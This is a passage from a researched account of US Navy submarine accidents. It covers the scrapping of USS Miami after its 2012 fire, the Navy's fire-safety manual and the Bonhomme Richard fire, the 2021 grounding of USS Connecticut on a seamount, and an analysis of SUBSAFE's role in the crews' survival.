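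### From a repair to the scrapyard

The Navy first planned to repair Miami. Vice Admiral Kevin McCoy, then head of NAVSEA, was hopeful because the yard had already removed many vital components for the overhaul, which saved them from the fire. Spare parts were also available from retired submarines of the same class.

The first repair estimate was $400 million, which soon rose to $450 million. In April 2013, the Navy found additional cracking on board, which NAVSEA recorded as raising the estimate to $700 million. NAVSEA did not specify where the cracks were, so it is unclear whether the pressure hull was damaged. Heat was a reasonable worry because submarine hull steel gets its strength from carefully controlled heating and cooling during manufacture, and a long fire can weaken it. The records that had supported Miami's certification described the steel before the fire, so engineers would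 have needed new evidence before letting the submarine dive.

In August 2013 the Navy told Congress that it was abandoning the repair. Seacoastonline's *Shipyard Formally Decommissioning USS Miami* (2014) reported that the Navy cited both the higher estimate and the automatic federal spending cuts then in force. Miami was therefore a total loss in the insurance sense, meaning that repair may be possible but costs too much. The Navy might have repaired the submarine if more money had been available.

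Naval Safety Command's *The Cost Of Doing Business As Usual* put the loss at 10 years of service. Repairing Miami for $700 million would have cost the Navy about $70 million for each of those years. San Francisco's repairs had cost about a seventh of the $700 million, and it was still deploying 11 years after its accident. Miami was in a Navy shipyard with its own fire department when it burned. No one had misread a chart or lost track of another ship, and no enemy was involved. Miami was the only submarine among these accidents that never returned to sea.

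### A manual for ships under repair

In February 2014 the Navy announced a fire safety and prevention manual for all ships under construction or repair. Vice Admiral William Hilarides, McCoy's successor, called it "the right long-term response to the watershed event the Miami fire represents" (Claims Journal, 2014).

The manual, usually called 8010, is meant to replace the protections that an overhaul takes away. It calls for temporary systems to detect and fight fires, a response plan, regular drills, and repair berths with adequate water and power. Hoses and cables that run through doorways must have quick-disconnect fittings within 10 feet of each fire boundary, so that sailors can disconnect them and shut the door.

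The manual did not prevent an even larger loss. On 12 July 2020, a fire broke out on USS Bonhomme Richard, an amphibious assault ship in its 88th week of maintenance in San Diego. The fire burned for five days, spread to 11 of the ship's 14 decks and caused more than $3 billion in damage. The Navy scrapped the ship. It attributed the fire to arson and charged a sailor, but a court-martial acquitted him.

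The findings on the response to the fire hold regardless of who started it. Navy Times' *USS Bonhomme Richard fire spread wildly due to repeated failures, investigation finds* (2021) reported that 19 months of work had left the ship's heat detection, communications and firefighting systems badly degraded. Vice Admiral Scott Conn, who led the investigation, wrote that "the ship was lost due to an inability to extinguish the fire," according to Professional Mariner. The U.S. Navy's summary cited "a lack of familiarity with requirements and procedural noncompliance at multiple levels of command."

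The *Major Fires Review* then checked how well the rest of the Navy was following the manual. Its teams visited 38 ships, as well as shipyards and piers, and found that compliance varied widely.

| Where | What the reviewers found in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Submarines | Relatively good compliance, but repetitive drills that did not practise the worst case |
| Aircraft carriers | Fewer than 10 percent of crew members knew what the manual was |
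| Navy-run shipyards | Generally compliant, though people tended to see fire safety as someone else's job |
| Regional centres that oversee private contractors | A score of 3.1 out of 10 for fire-safety preparedness |
| Navy piers used for maintenance outside its own shipyards | 22 of 119 berths met all the fire-safety requirements |

Submarines may have done better because their crews remembered Miami, as most of those interviewed did. Navy-run yards also work directly from the manual, while private yards get its rules through separate contract requirements that many sailors did not understand. Miami was the only submarine among the review's 15 cases, which is encouraging, but major fires are too rare for eight years without another on a submarine to prove much.

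The U.S. Navy review also helps explain why a manual written after one disaster had so little effect on the next. Commanding officers were reluctant to delay maintenance or raise its cost, so they accepted fire risks that they should have referred to their superiors. Supervisors allowed welding and similar work even where the contractor's fire plan broke the rules. The Navy had no formal headquarters process for judging major departures from the manual, whereas SUBSAFE has a separate technical authority to do this. The review recommended that the fleets draw on SUBSAFE, among other programmes, to improve their own.

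The Navy set up a board of senior officers to drive improvements in firefighting across the fleet, but the board spent about six years working through the actions that followed the Miami fire. Some of those actions, including work on automatic fire detection, were still unfinished in 2021. Ten of the 15 cases happened after the Navy set up the board.

In his endorsement of the U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Facts and Circumstances Surrounding the Fire* (2021) on Bonhomme Richard, Admiral Bill Lescher, the Navy's second most senior officer, cautioned that adding requirements does not necessarily solve problems. GAO (2023), the audit agency of Congress, found that the Navy had no service-wide goals or measures to show whether its fire training was making fires rarer or less severe.

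## USS Connecticut strikes a seamount, 2021

On 2 October 2021, the attack submarine USS Connecticut hit a seamount missing from its charts while travelling submerged through the South China Sea. The rules that the Navy wrote after USS San Francisco hit a seamount had been in force for 14 years. Nobody died, but 11 of the crew reported injuries, and five years later the submarine is still in a shipyard.

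In a statement on 7 October, listed on U.S. Pacific Fleet's *USS Connecticut (SSN 22)*, the Navy said that the submarine had struck an object. On 1 November, it identified the object as a seamount. By then Rear Admiral Christopher Cavanaugh had finished the command investigation, for which his team of 14 interviewed 34 people.

The Pacific Fleet released Cavanaugh's report in May 2022 with large parts blacked out as classified. The public version omits most of the submarine's speeds and depths, the soundings, the limits in its safe operating envelope, the moment of impact and all 14 findings on damage. The redactions removed less of Cavanaugh's opinions than of the findings that support them. For example, they removed the finding on the speed that Connecticut's officers first chose, but left an opinion that clears one of those officers of blame and gives the speed as 16 knots.

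### Two letters and a pier

Commander Cameron Aljilani took command of Connecticut in August 2019. Over the next 26 months, the submarine spent two days out of three away from its home port of Bremerton, Washington. Submarine Development Squadron Five, which prepared the submarine for deployment, developed serious doubts about how he ran it.

In July 2020 the squadron formally counselled Aljilani by letter for "inadequate supervisory oversight, ineffective accountability practices, and superficial self-assessment." In February 2021 it wrote again, telling him to address the command's overall performance, lack of improvement and reluctance to accept feedback.

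On 14 April 2021 Connecticut hit a pier while mooring at Naval Base Point Loma in San Diego. The crew held a safety stand-down, a pause for training, that covered recognising danger, formal communication and basic watchstanding. The squadron did not attend, according to U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Final Endorsement* (2022), the last review of Cavanaugh's report. In May the squadron lent Connecticut an officer from another submarine to run its operations department, because its planning was substandard.

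The squadron evaluated the crew from 7 to 13 May in preparation for an overseas deployment. Five days later, the officer investigating the pier collision reported that early, decisive action could have prevented it. He recommended administrative or disciplinary action for dereliction of duty against Aljilani, the executive officer, the navigator, the assistant navigator and the officer of the deck.

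On 20 May the squadron commander accepted all the findings but described the collision as "anomalous performance and not systematic failure." He had watched the crew make a safe landing on 13 May. With the evaluation complete, he certified "the safe navigation of the ship through all phases of submarine operations." He handed over the squadron the next day. U.S. Third Fleet certified Connecticut as ready to deploy on 24 May, and the squadron formally counselled Aljilani and four others about the pier collision on 25 May. The submarine sailed on 27 May, ahead of schedule.

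The squadron had already told Aljilani twice in writing that something was wrong, so it had less reason to treat the collision with the pier as a fluke. Holding back every submarine after a bad landing would leave few at sea, but a single good landing was weak evidence that he had fixed the problem. It was even weaker evidence that he could plan a route across a poorly surveyed sea.

The evaluation also missed some key people. The quartermaster of the watch, the sailor most directly concerned with navigation, plots the submarine's position and monitors the depth of water. The man on that watch when Connecticut ran aground had joined on 5 May, and Cavanaugh's footnotes indicate that the squadron did not examine him as quartermaster later that month.

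Inspectors came aboard in August for a mid-deployment check. They simulated a loss of soundings, and then soundings shallow enough to reach the yellow and red limits that the Navy had introduced in 2007. They rated the crew's response satisfactory, but noted that the watch had not fully investigated why the soundings were abnormal. They recorded no other weakness in navigation.

### The temporary route

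In early October, Connecticut was heading towards Okinawa for what the Navy called a humanitarian evacuation. That term usually means taking a sailor off the submarine for a personal emergency, but the censors removed the details of this one. The orders came from Task Force 74, which directs American submarines in the region, and Cavanaugh judged them well within the crew's ability.

Senior crew members met on 1 October to plan the voyage. The navigator is not on the list of those present. According to the watch schedule, he was in charge of the control room then.

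A submarine normally follows a track that its electronic chart system has safety-checked and that the navigator and captain have approved. Connecticut's assistant navigator had the watch team draw a "temporary route", which gets fewer automatic checks and has no built-in approval step. The Navy's manual allows temporary routes if a submarine has its own process for reviewing them, but Connecticut had none. Aljilani approved the route verbally without reviewing it in detail. Quartermasters then adjusted it as they went, which broke the manual's rules but was what Aljilani expected. He described the route to investigators as his "commander's intent".

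The crew could have judged how far to trust the chart by using the chart system to shade surveyed areas. The temporary route ran through both surveyed and unsurveyed water. The navigator's standing orders required the shading to be on, yet neither he nor Aljilani knew that the system had this information. Aljilani also believed, wrongly, that a special classified chart for submerged navigation covered the area. The assistant navigator knew about the shading but did not use it, because a message from Task Force 74 had led him to think that the soundings there were excellent.

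The officers also failed to mark at least ten charted hazards near where Connecticut ran aground. Two were depths shallower than the maximum allowed by the submarine's safe operating envelope, so an officer could have stayed within Aljilani's limits and still hit charted seabed. Others were patches of "discolored water", the same kind of warning that San Francisco's crew had left in a drawer.

The officer of the deck knew that some of these hazards were unmarked. He told investigators that he expected an approved plan to show hazards as "stay out" areas, red zones the submarine must not enter. Aljilani said he would normally provide these areas, but if there were none, he expected the officer of the deck to steer around the hazards.

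The seamount that Connecticut hit was not one of the ten hazards, but Cavanaugh argued that marking them would have led the officers to recognise the area as restricted waters instead of open ocean. Navy practice would then have required a modified piloting party, which adds people in the control room to concentrate on navigation. A larger team would probably have dealt with the later soundings better, but this does not prove that it would have avoided the uncharted seamount. There is a stronger case that correcting the crew's other omissions, above all their failure to slow down, would have prevented the collision.

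The speed agreed at the planning meeting was 16 knots. Aljilani later increased it without involving the operations officer who had led the meeting. His reason is redacted, but according to one unredacted finding, he wanted to send requests for spare parts in time to collect them during the evacuation. Cavanaugh used a speed of 24 knots when discussing the submarine's depth-sounding equipment, which was presumably close to the submarine's speed at impact. If so, an impact at the agreed speed would have had less than half the energy.

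### Lost soundings and a deleted warning

The watch that ran Connecticut aground came on duty at 23:30 on 1 October by Greenwich time, which the crew used in their logs. Local time was eight hours ahead. The officer of the deck was the submarine's engineer.

The quartermaster tried and failed to measure the water depth at 01:15, 01:45 and 02:00. Aljilani's standing orders prescribed what to do after a loss of soundings, but the quartermaster did not follow them any of the three times.

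The crew had grown used to losing soundings at high speed. They reported that their aft sounder, one of two fathometers on the hull, worked less well above 16 knots, but according to a Navy technical manual it should work normally at 24 knots with up to 1,400 fathoms of water beneath the keel. Speed should not have caused the losses if the manual was right and the water was no deeper than that. If the crew was right, Aljilani's increase in speed took away the measurement they most needed over an unsurveyed seabed. Either way, they had good reason to slow down until they got a reading.

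At 04:24, less than two hours before Connecticut hit the seamount, the assistant navigator told the quartermaster to delete a red "stay out" area around a charted hazard close to the route. He did not explain why, and the quartermaster obeyed. The area would have required the officer of the deck to call up the piloting party. Cavanaugh called this the assistant navigator's most egregious failure, because the most experienced navigator on board had prevented a junior sailor from marking a danger.

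Aljilani attended a daily briefing at 05:00 with the executive officer, the navigator and the assistant navigator. The submarine's operational safety officer led it. The Navy's manual lets a captain use that officer as an independent check on whether a plan is working safely, but Aljilani had not wanted him to do that.

About an hour before the grounding, the watch found significant errors in the safe operating envelope. The errors were a good reason to stop and examine the whole plan, but Aljilani approved new limits without consulting the navigator, and the submarine kept going.

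The sounder's trace, a running plot of the echoes from the seabed, stopped matching the chart at 05:18. The quartermaster noticed at 05:30 and told the officer of the deck. The quartermaster later told investigators that he then took three consecutive soundings that matched the chart, and reported this at 05:35. He didn't log them, and the recorded trace shows a mismatch until 05:40. He may have misread the trace or misremembered the time, but the recording is the better evidence. Neither man looked back to see how the soundings had been changing.

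A little after 06:00, the trace showed the seabed rising fast and then levelling off at a depth still shallower than charted. The officer of the deck asked whether the instrument had "spiked". The section's navigation supervisor, who was off watch, had come into the control room after the crew's cleaning period. At 06:16 the three of them discussed switching the sounder to a mode that might give a clearer reading but would be easier for other vessels to detect. The officer of the deck meant to call Aljilani for permission, though the standing orders did not require it.

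He told investigators that the soundings had worried him, but that he saw no need for aggressive action and never considered slowing down. He began to bring the submarine up, but at an angle of only one degree because the crew were just finishing the cleaning. The diving officer, who supervised the men at the controls, did not know about the soundings. At 24 knots, a submarine climbing at one degree rises only about 42 feet a minute, compared with about 420 feet at ten degrees.

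At about 06:18 the sonar supervisor noticed a trace near the bow and classified it as marine life. Connecticut hit the seamount within the same minute.

### A steady number over a rising seabed

The watch could read the depth of water beneath the keel from a trace of the seabed or from a figure on a digital display beside it. As the trace rose towards the submarine, the figure stayed large and steady, and no alarm sounded.

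Cavanaugh traced this to the display's "coasting algorithm" and recommended an upgrade. In tracking equipment, coasting means carrying an old estimate forward when new measurements are missing or look unreliable. This keeps the displayed figure steady when echoes fade over steep slopes or bounce off fish.

Suppose the display has been showing 500 fathoms and the next echoes suggest 300, then 150. A coasting display may treat the sudden change as noise and continue to show 500. If the alarm uses the displayed figure, it will not sound, even with its limit set at 300. Such a display is least reliable when the seabed rises suddenly and the crew most needs an accurate depth. The published report does not explain Connecticut's software in this detail, but the software's behaviour fits this example.

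It is hard to say how much the fault mattered. The officer of the deck had seen the correct evidence on the trace, and the published interview evidence does not mention anyone relying on the digital figure. But he wondered whether the trace was wrong, and a steady, misleading number next to it must have encouraged that doubt. On Greeneville, by contrast, the computer was right and the technician overruled it.

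The submarine also had a faulty forward sounder. Technicians had restored it the day before deployment, but it gave trouble throughout the voyage and did not work in its deep-water modes. Cavanaugh concluded that it would not have prevented the grounding even if it had worked perfectly, because at 24 knots it would have given only a few more seconds of warning than the aft one. The submarine's speed and length support his conclusion. Connecticut was covering about 40 feet a second and is only 353 feet long, so a sounder pointing straight down from anywhere on the hull could give at most nine seconds more warning than another.

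He did acknowledge that repeated faults in both sounders may have made the watch slower to believe what they saw. Crew members told him the problem affected all three Seawolf-class submarines, including Connecticut. According to the U.S. Pacific Fleet, NAVSEA data later showed that it did not affect all three.

### Up, down and up again

The sailor steering the submarine pulled his controls to full rise as soon as it hit the seamount. The officer of the deck, whose shoulder blade had broken against a piece of equipment, ordered a depth of 160 feet, which would have kept Connecticut below the hulls of passing ships until the crew could check for them. The diving officer didn't hear the order. Within a minute the submarine was pointing up at 31 degrees and heading for the surface. The diving officer also missed an order to stop the engines and slow the ascent.

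Connecticut broke the surface at 06:19, and nobody raised a periscope until 06:20. The sonar supervisor had reported no other vessels before the impact, but the main sonar was badly degraded afterward, so the crew had almost no way to check what was above as the submarine came up.

The submarine had reached the surface through its speed and steep angle, with its ballast tanks still full. By 06:23 it had almost stopped. Its planes could not hold it up without movement, and it began to sink.

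The crew tried to lighten the submarine by pumping water out of its auxiliary tanks, the smaller tanks used to adjust its weight. They had set up the pumping system correctly, but it moved no water. They then tried the engines. By 06:24 Connecticut was at 74 feet and going deeper, and Aljilani ordered an emergency blow. The submarine returned to the surface and stayed there.

Soule (2026), in *USS Connecticut, after crashes, bedbugs and polar bear encounters, nears return*, attributed the early difficulty to the high-pressure air system and said the crew used the pumps to work around it. But according to the investigation, the pumps failed first, and the crew then turned to the emergency blow, which SUBSAFE covers. The published findings record no fault in the emergency blow.

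A sailor had been standing by to start the blow since 06:19, five minutes before the order came. The public report does not explain the delay. Waiting may have seemed reasonable while the submarine was still rising, but it was much harder to justify once the pumps had failed. Cavanaugh was satisfied with the outcome and judged that the crew had acted effectively after the impact.

Confusion followed the impact. Three officers in turn controlled the submarine's movements between then and 06:24. Someone reported that a pipe carrying lubricating oil for the engines had burst, which could have disabled the submarine's propulsion. The leak turned out to be about five gallons of cooking oil that the crew had stored near the propeller shaft.

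At 06:30 the crew got the pumps working and began pumping out about 100,000 pounds of water, roughly half a percent of the submarine's submerged weight. Forty minutes later the control unit of one pump glowed red and began to smoke. The crew knew the unit tended to overheat and had posted someone to watch it. They cut the power and put out the fire within five minutes. Aljilani ordered continuous low-pressure air into the ballast tanks, as San Francisco's crew had done in 2005.

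### Injuries, and the missing damage findings

Eleven people reported injuries. The worst were a broken shoulder blade and a head wound with signs of concussion. The other nine people had minor complaints, and the medic decided that one of them was not hurt. On the way to Guam, the crew also identified seven sailors who would benefit from mental health treatment, and the medic said that the number had since grown to about 50.

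Cavanaugh thought a grounding at this speed and depth could have killed people or sunk the submarine. Connecticut reached Guam on 8 October. Its bow dome had come off on the way, and divers found rocks in two of the ballast tanks. The propulsion plant was undamaged.

The public record is much weaker on the pressure hull. The 14 damage findings are blank, and the Navy has not published the structural assessment that engineers made in Guam. The visible findings do not mention water entering the compartments where people lived and worked, although Aljilani asked for reports of flooding as soon as he reached the control room. They also do not describe the pressure hull as undamaged.

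Naval News' *U.S. Navy Commences USS Connecticut (SSN 22) Repairs* (2023) provides the best later evidence, quoting the Navy as saying that an assessment had confirmed that Connecticut "can be fully restored for unrestricted operations." Engineers would hardly have concluded this if the pressure hull were beyond repair, but the statement would be equally true whether the hull was intact or damaged but repairable.

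### Fault on board and ashore

Vice Admiral Karl Thomas, commander of the U.S. 7th Fleet, removed Aljilani along with the executive officer and the chief of the boat on 4 November 2021. Cavanaugh had recommended disciplinary hearings for six people: Aljilani, the executive officer, the navigator, the assistant navigator, the officer of the deck and the quartermaster. By April 2022 the Pacific Fleet listed action on all six as complete, except for the formal paperwork to end five of their assignments.

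The quartermaster is the hardest of the six to judge. He missed the lost soundings and misjudged the later ones. But he had tried to mark a hazard until a superior stopped him, and at the end he argued for a clearer sounding. Cavanaugh attributed the quartermaster's failures partly to "the environment in which he was trained and developed" but still recommended punishment.

That remark is hard to reconcile with Cavanaugh's decision about what to leave out. Crew surveys had pointed to possible morale problems and to tension with the squadron's staff, but he omitted these because he decided they had no causal connection to the grounding. TWZ's *The Story Of How The Submarine USS Connecticut Crashed* still reads his report as an account of a weak command environment and lax attitudes. That reading is fair, since Cavanaugh himself wrote that the chief of the boat had fostered the environment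 that allowed the accident to happen.

He found that the commanders ashore had certified Connecticut in accordance with every applicable instruction, and he recommended punishment only for the submarine's crew. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the Pacific Fleet commander, went further in his April 2022 endorsement, writing that the squadron, the Pacific submarine force and Task Force 74 had all "missed critical opportunities to identify and correct root causes of operational deficiencies". He saw a tension between the need to deploy Connecticut on time and its readiness.

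Paparo also rewrote one of Cavanaugh's opinions. Cavanaugh had blamed Connecticut's leaders for not learning from the pier collision. Paparo listed the squadron first among those at fault and added that neither it nor the submarine had dealt with the root causes during training and certification.

The squadron briefed the Pacific submarine force and Task Force 74 on Connecticut's readiness on 19 May. According to the revised findings, the briefing covered the pier collision and the weaknesses of the leadership team, but the commander of Task Force 74 did not recall hearing about the collision. Connecticut had reported it by voice but never sent the formal incident report that Navy rules required. The final endorsement of the pier investigation came on 24 June, four weeks after the submarine had sailed.

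Paparo found no misconduct or neglect ashore and said the fleet would take "appropriate administrative action" over the squadron's former commander. U.S. Pacific Fleet's public summary, *U.S. Navy releases command investigation into the USS Connecticut grounding* (2022), mentions improvements to deployment certification but attributes the accident to "unit-level errors" and criticises no commander ashore.

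Bryan Clark, a retired submariner at the Hudson Institute think tank, told Military Times that the accident "could have been predicted" (*Before the submarine Connecticut and its crew collided with an undersea mountain*, 2022). He cited the poor command climate, the repeated interventions with Aljilani and the collision with a pier. He has a strong case that Connecticut needed more help before it sailed. But this evidence doesn't establish that a grounding was predictable, since nobody has published how many other crews received similar letters, or bumped a pier, and then deployed without trouble.

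### Performing for inspectors

Cavanaugh concluded that Connecticut "peaked" for inspections. The crew met the standard during the evaluation in May and the check in August, but its leaders did not maintain it day to day, when nobody from outside was watching.

The censors removed most of the detailed results, so outsiders can't see how good those peaks were. The clearest comparison is the crew's handling of lost soundings, which supports him. In August the crew responded satisfactorily to a simulated loss of soundings, but in October the quartermaster lost soundings three times in 45 minutes and never took the required steps.

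A second explanation for the August result is that the inspectors detected the weakness but passed the watch for its immediate response and gave too little weight to its failure to investigate the abnormal soundings. They had noted that failure, and the watch on 2 October made much the same mistake. Both explanations are probably partly true, and both limit what an inspection can establish about a crew.

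Formal qualifications had not revealed the problem either, since every key member of the watch was qualified for his position. Cavanaugh described Connecticut's captain, executive officer and department heads as fully qualified for their jobs but "a particularly weak team".

### Corrective actions and chart warnings

The final version of the investigation listed 28 corrective actions. By April 2022 the Navy had completed 14 and was working on 13, and it described the remaining one as continuing indefinitely. Many of the descriptions of these actions are blacked out.

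After the grounding, every submarine crew stopped for training on its lessons. The submarine force began reviewing its whole system for training and certifying crews, and Cavanaugh wanted future exercises to include poor charts, lost soundings and uncharted features. The force was also adding "360" reviews to its process for qualifying officers for command. These reviews usually collect opinions from an officer's subordinates and peers as well as superiors, so they might reveal habits that a crew hides from inspectors.

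Cavanaugh's most specific proposals concerned the electronic chart. Charts grade the quality of the survey behind each area from A1 (best) to D, with U for unassessed areas. He recommended that the system show these grades and automatically warn the crew when the submarine approached an area graded C, D or U. He also recommended that it display the depth of each underwater hazard without requiring a click, and draw a "stay out" area around every hazard by default.

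Connecticut's crew had to mark each hazard by hand, and missed at least ten. With the last change, the areas would have appeared automatically and stayed unless the crew deliberately removed them. Cavanaugh wanted operators to be able to remove them, so the assistant navigator could still have ordered the deletion at 04:24. The survey warning looks more useful, because it was the only one of the three that could have drawn attention to water where the chart showed nothing wrong. But much of the ocean is poorly surveyed, and a crew that sees the same warning all day may stop noticing it.

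Cavanaugh also suggested adding reliable chart data from allies. His evidence included Japanese naval charts, but the public report does not show whether they included the seamount. The endorsement's comments on the chart proposals and the depth display are blacked out too, so the public does not know whether the Navy adopted them.

### Nearly six years out of service

Connecticut crossed the Pacific to San Diego, then went north to the Puget Sound Naval Shipyard, where the Navy planned to repair it during an already scheduled major overhaul. The overhaul began in February 2023. The submarine's expected return has been delayed repeatedly.

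| Date of the estimate | Expected return to service |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | September 2025 |
| July 2023 | Early 2026 |
| July 2025 | Late 2026 |
| June 2026 | September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Summer 2027 |

The shipyard's dry docks caused one early delay. Navy Times' *Stricken sub Connecticut returns to maintenance after dry dock upgrade* (2023) reported that the Navy had suspended submarine work in four of them because they might not withstand a large earthquake. Connecticut returned to its dock in July 2023.

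*Heavily Damaged Submarine USS Connecticut Now Won't Return To Service Until 2027* (Trevithick and Altman, 28 September 2026) gives the most recent date for the submarine's return to service. SlashGear's *Damaged Nuclear Sub Dashes US Navy Hopes For A 2026 Return*, which draws on that article, puts the target at summer 2027 and reports that the reason for the newest delay is unknown.

One reason for the long repair is that parts are hard to find. San Francisco received the bow of a retiring submarine in its class, but the Navy built only three Seawolf-class submarines and has retired none, so there was no spare bow for Connecticut. Soule reported that a custom-built bow dome alone took more than three years.

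The Navy has not disclosed the full cost. Congress approved $50 million for the repairs in 2021, and according to SlashGear, Forbes reported in June 2026 that the total could exceed $80 million. TWZ's *New Sonar Dome For The Navy's Stricken USS Connecticut Submarine* described the early funding as only a first instalment and put San Francisco's estimated $79 million repair at almost $109 million after inflation. That repair used a ready-made bow, so $80 million looks like a minimum for Connecticut.

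The Navy plans to retire Connecticut in 2031. If it returns in summer 2027, it will have been out of service for nearly six years and will have about four left. Joe Courtney, a congressman from Connecticut, told Soule that the Navy might keep it longer, depending on the state of the hull and how much fuel remains in the reactor.

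## How far hull certification explains the survival of the crews

Popular accounts of San Francisco's collision often credit SUBSAFE with saving the submarine. IFLScience's *This Is What Happened When a US Nuclear Submarine Crashed* called its survival "only possible because of the SUBSAFE program." The National Interest's *How Tough are U.S. Navy Submarines?* said the pressure hull and reactor stayed intact "thanks to" the programme. The same reasoning would apply to Connecticut, which also hit a seamount at speed and returned to port.

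The argument has four premises:

1. The pressure hull held.
2. The systems for getting back to the surface worked.
3. The Navy had certified the hull and those systems.
4. Without certification, one or the other would probably have failed.

The first three claims are largely true, but they would also be true if SUBSAFE had made no difference. The argument therefore depends on the fourth, which is much harder to establish.

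### What held and what worked

San Francisco's hull kept the sea out. DVIDS's *Navy Sub Runs Aground in Pacific* (2005), the Defense Department's first report, described the hull as intact, and the Navy later decided it was worth fitting with a new bow. Connecticut's hull evidently held well enough to keep the crew alive, although the Navy has not published how the impact affected the hull.

San Francisco's emergency blow barely worked because the torn forward tanks could not hold the air. A crewman named Hager was responsible for reporting when the submarine began to rise. In an interview quoted in The National Interest's *This Picture Proves a U.S. Nuclear Submarine Can Smash Into a 'Mountain'*, he recalled "absolute silence in control" while the others waited for his report.

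Connecticut first reached the surface using only its speed and steep angle. It needed the emergency blow about five minutes later, when it had lost speed and begun to sink.

Both submarines were almost certainly certified, because the Navy requires certification for unrestricted operations.

### Sea pressure and a collision are different loads

The Navy promises only watertightness and recovery under SUBSAFE, although IFLScience described the programme's purpose as ensuring that the hull would keep its integrity "whatever happened". Sullivan, NASA and NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023) do not mention strength in a collision when they describe that purpose. The SUBSAFE manual or a submarine's design specifications may still set requirements that help in a collision.

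The reactor's own design more likely explains its survival than SUBSAFE does. NASA reported that Naval Reactors, which runs a separate programme, gives its propulsion plants a "rugged design for battle shock".

At 525 feet, the sea presses on a hull with about 230 pounds per square inch, or 16 times the pressure of the air inside. On a flat disc 33 feet across, roughly the width of USS San Francisco, that is about 13,000 tonnes of force.

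A collision can produce a force of similar size. A moving submarine's energy is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. San Francisco's published submerged displacement is about 6,900 tons, or 7 million kilograms. At 33 knots, or 17 metres per second, its energy was:

½ × 7,000,000 × 17² ≈ 1 billion joules

That is roughly the energy of 240 kilograms of TNT. If the bow crumpled by 5 to 10 metres as the submarine stopped, the average force was between 10,000 and 20,000 tonnes. The crumpling distance is an assumption, so the force is only a rough estimate.

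| | San Francisco | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| Published submerged displacement | About 6,900 tons | About 9,100 tons |
| Speed at impact | 26 to 33 knots | Probably about 24 knots |
| Energy before impact | 0.6 to 1 billion joules | About 0.7 billion joules |

The speeds are the main uncertainty. According to MarineLink, the Navy's investigation gave San Francisco's speed only as "flank (maximum) speed". *How Tough are U.S. Navy Submarines?* put it at over 30 knots, but The National Interest's *A U.S. Navy Attack Submarine Slammed Into an 'Underwater Mountain'* gave 30 miles per hour (26 knots). Connecticut's 24 knots comes from Cavanaugh's discussion of its depth sounders. The two submarines therefore had similar amounts of energy, and which had more is uncertain.

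San Francisco's bow probably had to absorb more of the submarine's kinetic energy than Connecticut's did. San Francisco slowed to about 4 knots almost at once, losing more than 98 percent of that energy. Connecticut still had enough speed to climb to the surface within about a minute, so it may have struck a more glancing blow. Its engines were also still driving it forward.

Although the forces are of similar size, they act on the hull in different ways. Sea pressure is steady, and engineers can calculate it in advance for any depth. It squeezes the hull from all sides, and a round hull with strong internal rings resists that well. Hitting a rock puts a sudden load on one place, which can dent or tear the hull, and the jolt shakes every pipe and machine on board. A successful deep dive shows that a hull can withstand sea pressure, but it does not test whether the hull can withstand an impact.

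The two loads can also combine. A dent makes a cylinder less round, so it may buckle at a pressure it would otherwise withstand easily. Both crews had good reason to surface quickly even if no water was coming in.

### Design, workmanship, crew and luck

The claim that SUBSAFE certification helped the crews survive makes sense only if the alternative is a submarine built and maintained as carelessly as Thresher was. An identical submarine without the certification records would have had an equally strong hull.

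Even a submarine without SUBSAFE certification might have had a hull strong enough to survive San Francisco's collision. Thresher was designed before SUBSAFE existed, and NAVSEA gives its test depth as 1,300 feet, more than twice San Francisco's depth at impact. In the Navy's account, Thresher's loss began with failed pipe joints, and its hull collapsed only after the submarine had sunk too deep.

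Other old submarines were stronger than their test depths required. *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018) describes how USS Chopper, a diesel submarine built at the end of the Second World War, lost electrical power off Cuba in 1969. It tipped almost vertical, with its bow at 1,011 feet and its stern at 720, although its test depth was 400 feet. It returned to port under its own power, but the strain had damaged the hull so badly that the Navy retired it. Later maintenance may have helped Chopper survive, but its basic design predated SUBSAFE by almost 20 years.

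National Security Journal's *A U.S. Navy Nuclear Attack Submarine Hit An Underwater Mountain Head-on* quotes an anonymous engineer who said American submarines "can take a pounding" because they were built to fight the Soviet Union. He offers no calculations, but a submarine designed for war would need some resistance to shock. Design's contribution to the crews' survival is also hard to separate from SUBSAFE's, because design is one of the four things SUBSAFE certifies.

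The case that SUBSAFE helped the crew survive is stronger for pipes than for the hull. The collision shook all of San Francisco's piping and tore open its forward tanks at 525 feet. At that depth, water would enter through a broken four-inch pipe at roughly 15 to 30 tonnes a minute. One such leak would not have sunk the submarine in a minute, but it would have added weight while the crew were struggling to make the submarine lighter. Spray could also have damaged electrical equipment, as the Navy believes it did on Thresher.

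Thresher may have had more than 400 substandard joints. Nobody knows how many would have failed in a collision, because a poor joint can hold for years. Cox notes that some acoustic experts doubt the Navy's account of Thresher, because recordings of the sinking lack the loud noise that a leak at that depth should have made. If they are right, the joints may have been less dangerous than the Navy thought.

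The blow system is a better argument that certification helped crews survive. San Francisco had briefly lost propulsion, so its crew needed compressed air to rise, and they had to keep supplying it because the forward tanks leaked. Ice in the pipes, which probably blocked Thresher's system, could have been fatal. The risk was lower than on Thresher because San Francisco was much shallower, but San Francisco had almost no buoyancy to spare.

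Survival also depended on how the crews used their equipment. San Francisco's crew started the blow within moments, then kept the submarine afloat for more than two days. The National Interest's *A Navy Nuclear Submarine Crashed Into an 'Underwater Mountain' at Top Speed* called their actions "essential to the submarine's survival", but also credited SUBSAFE. According to MarineLink, Vice Admiral Greenert removed Commander Mooney from command but praised his performance after the impact. Connecticut's crew raised the planes at once and later restarted the failed pumps.

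Both crews were lucky in where their submarines hit. San Francisco struck with its bow, where the sonar dome, sonar sphere and ballast tanks lay between the rock and the pressure hull. These structures were designed for listening and buoyancy, but they crumpled and absorbed energy. The middle of the submarine has no such buffer, so if San Francisco had turned slightly and scraped its side along the seamount, the rock might have reached the pressure hull. Its crew was also fortunate that the rear ballast tanks survived, because the forward tanks alone could not have lifted the submarine.

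The evidence supports a weaker claim than IFLScience's. SUBSAFE probably improved San Francisco's chances substantially by making a second emergency, such as flooding or a frozen blow system, less likely, though it may not have been necessary for the crew's survival. The case is weaker for Connecticut, which reached the surface without the emergency blow and might have stayed there using its engines if the blow had failed. But if the collision shook its pipes badly, sound joints may have mattered just as much.

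### One submarine every three years

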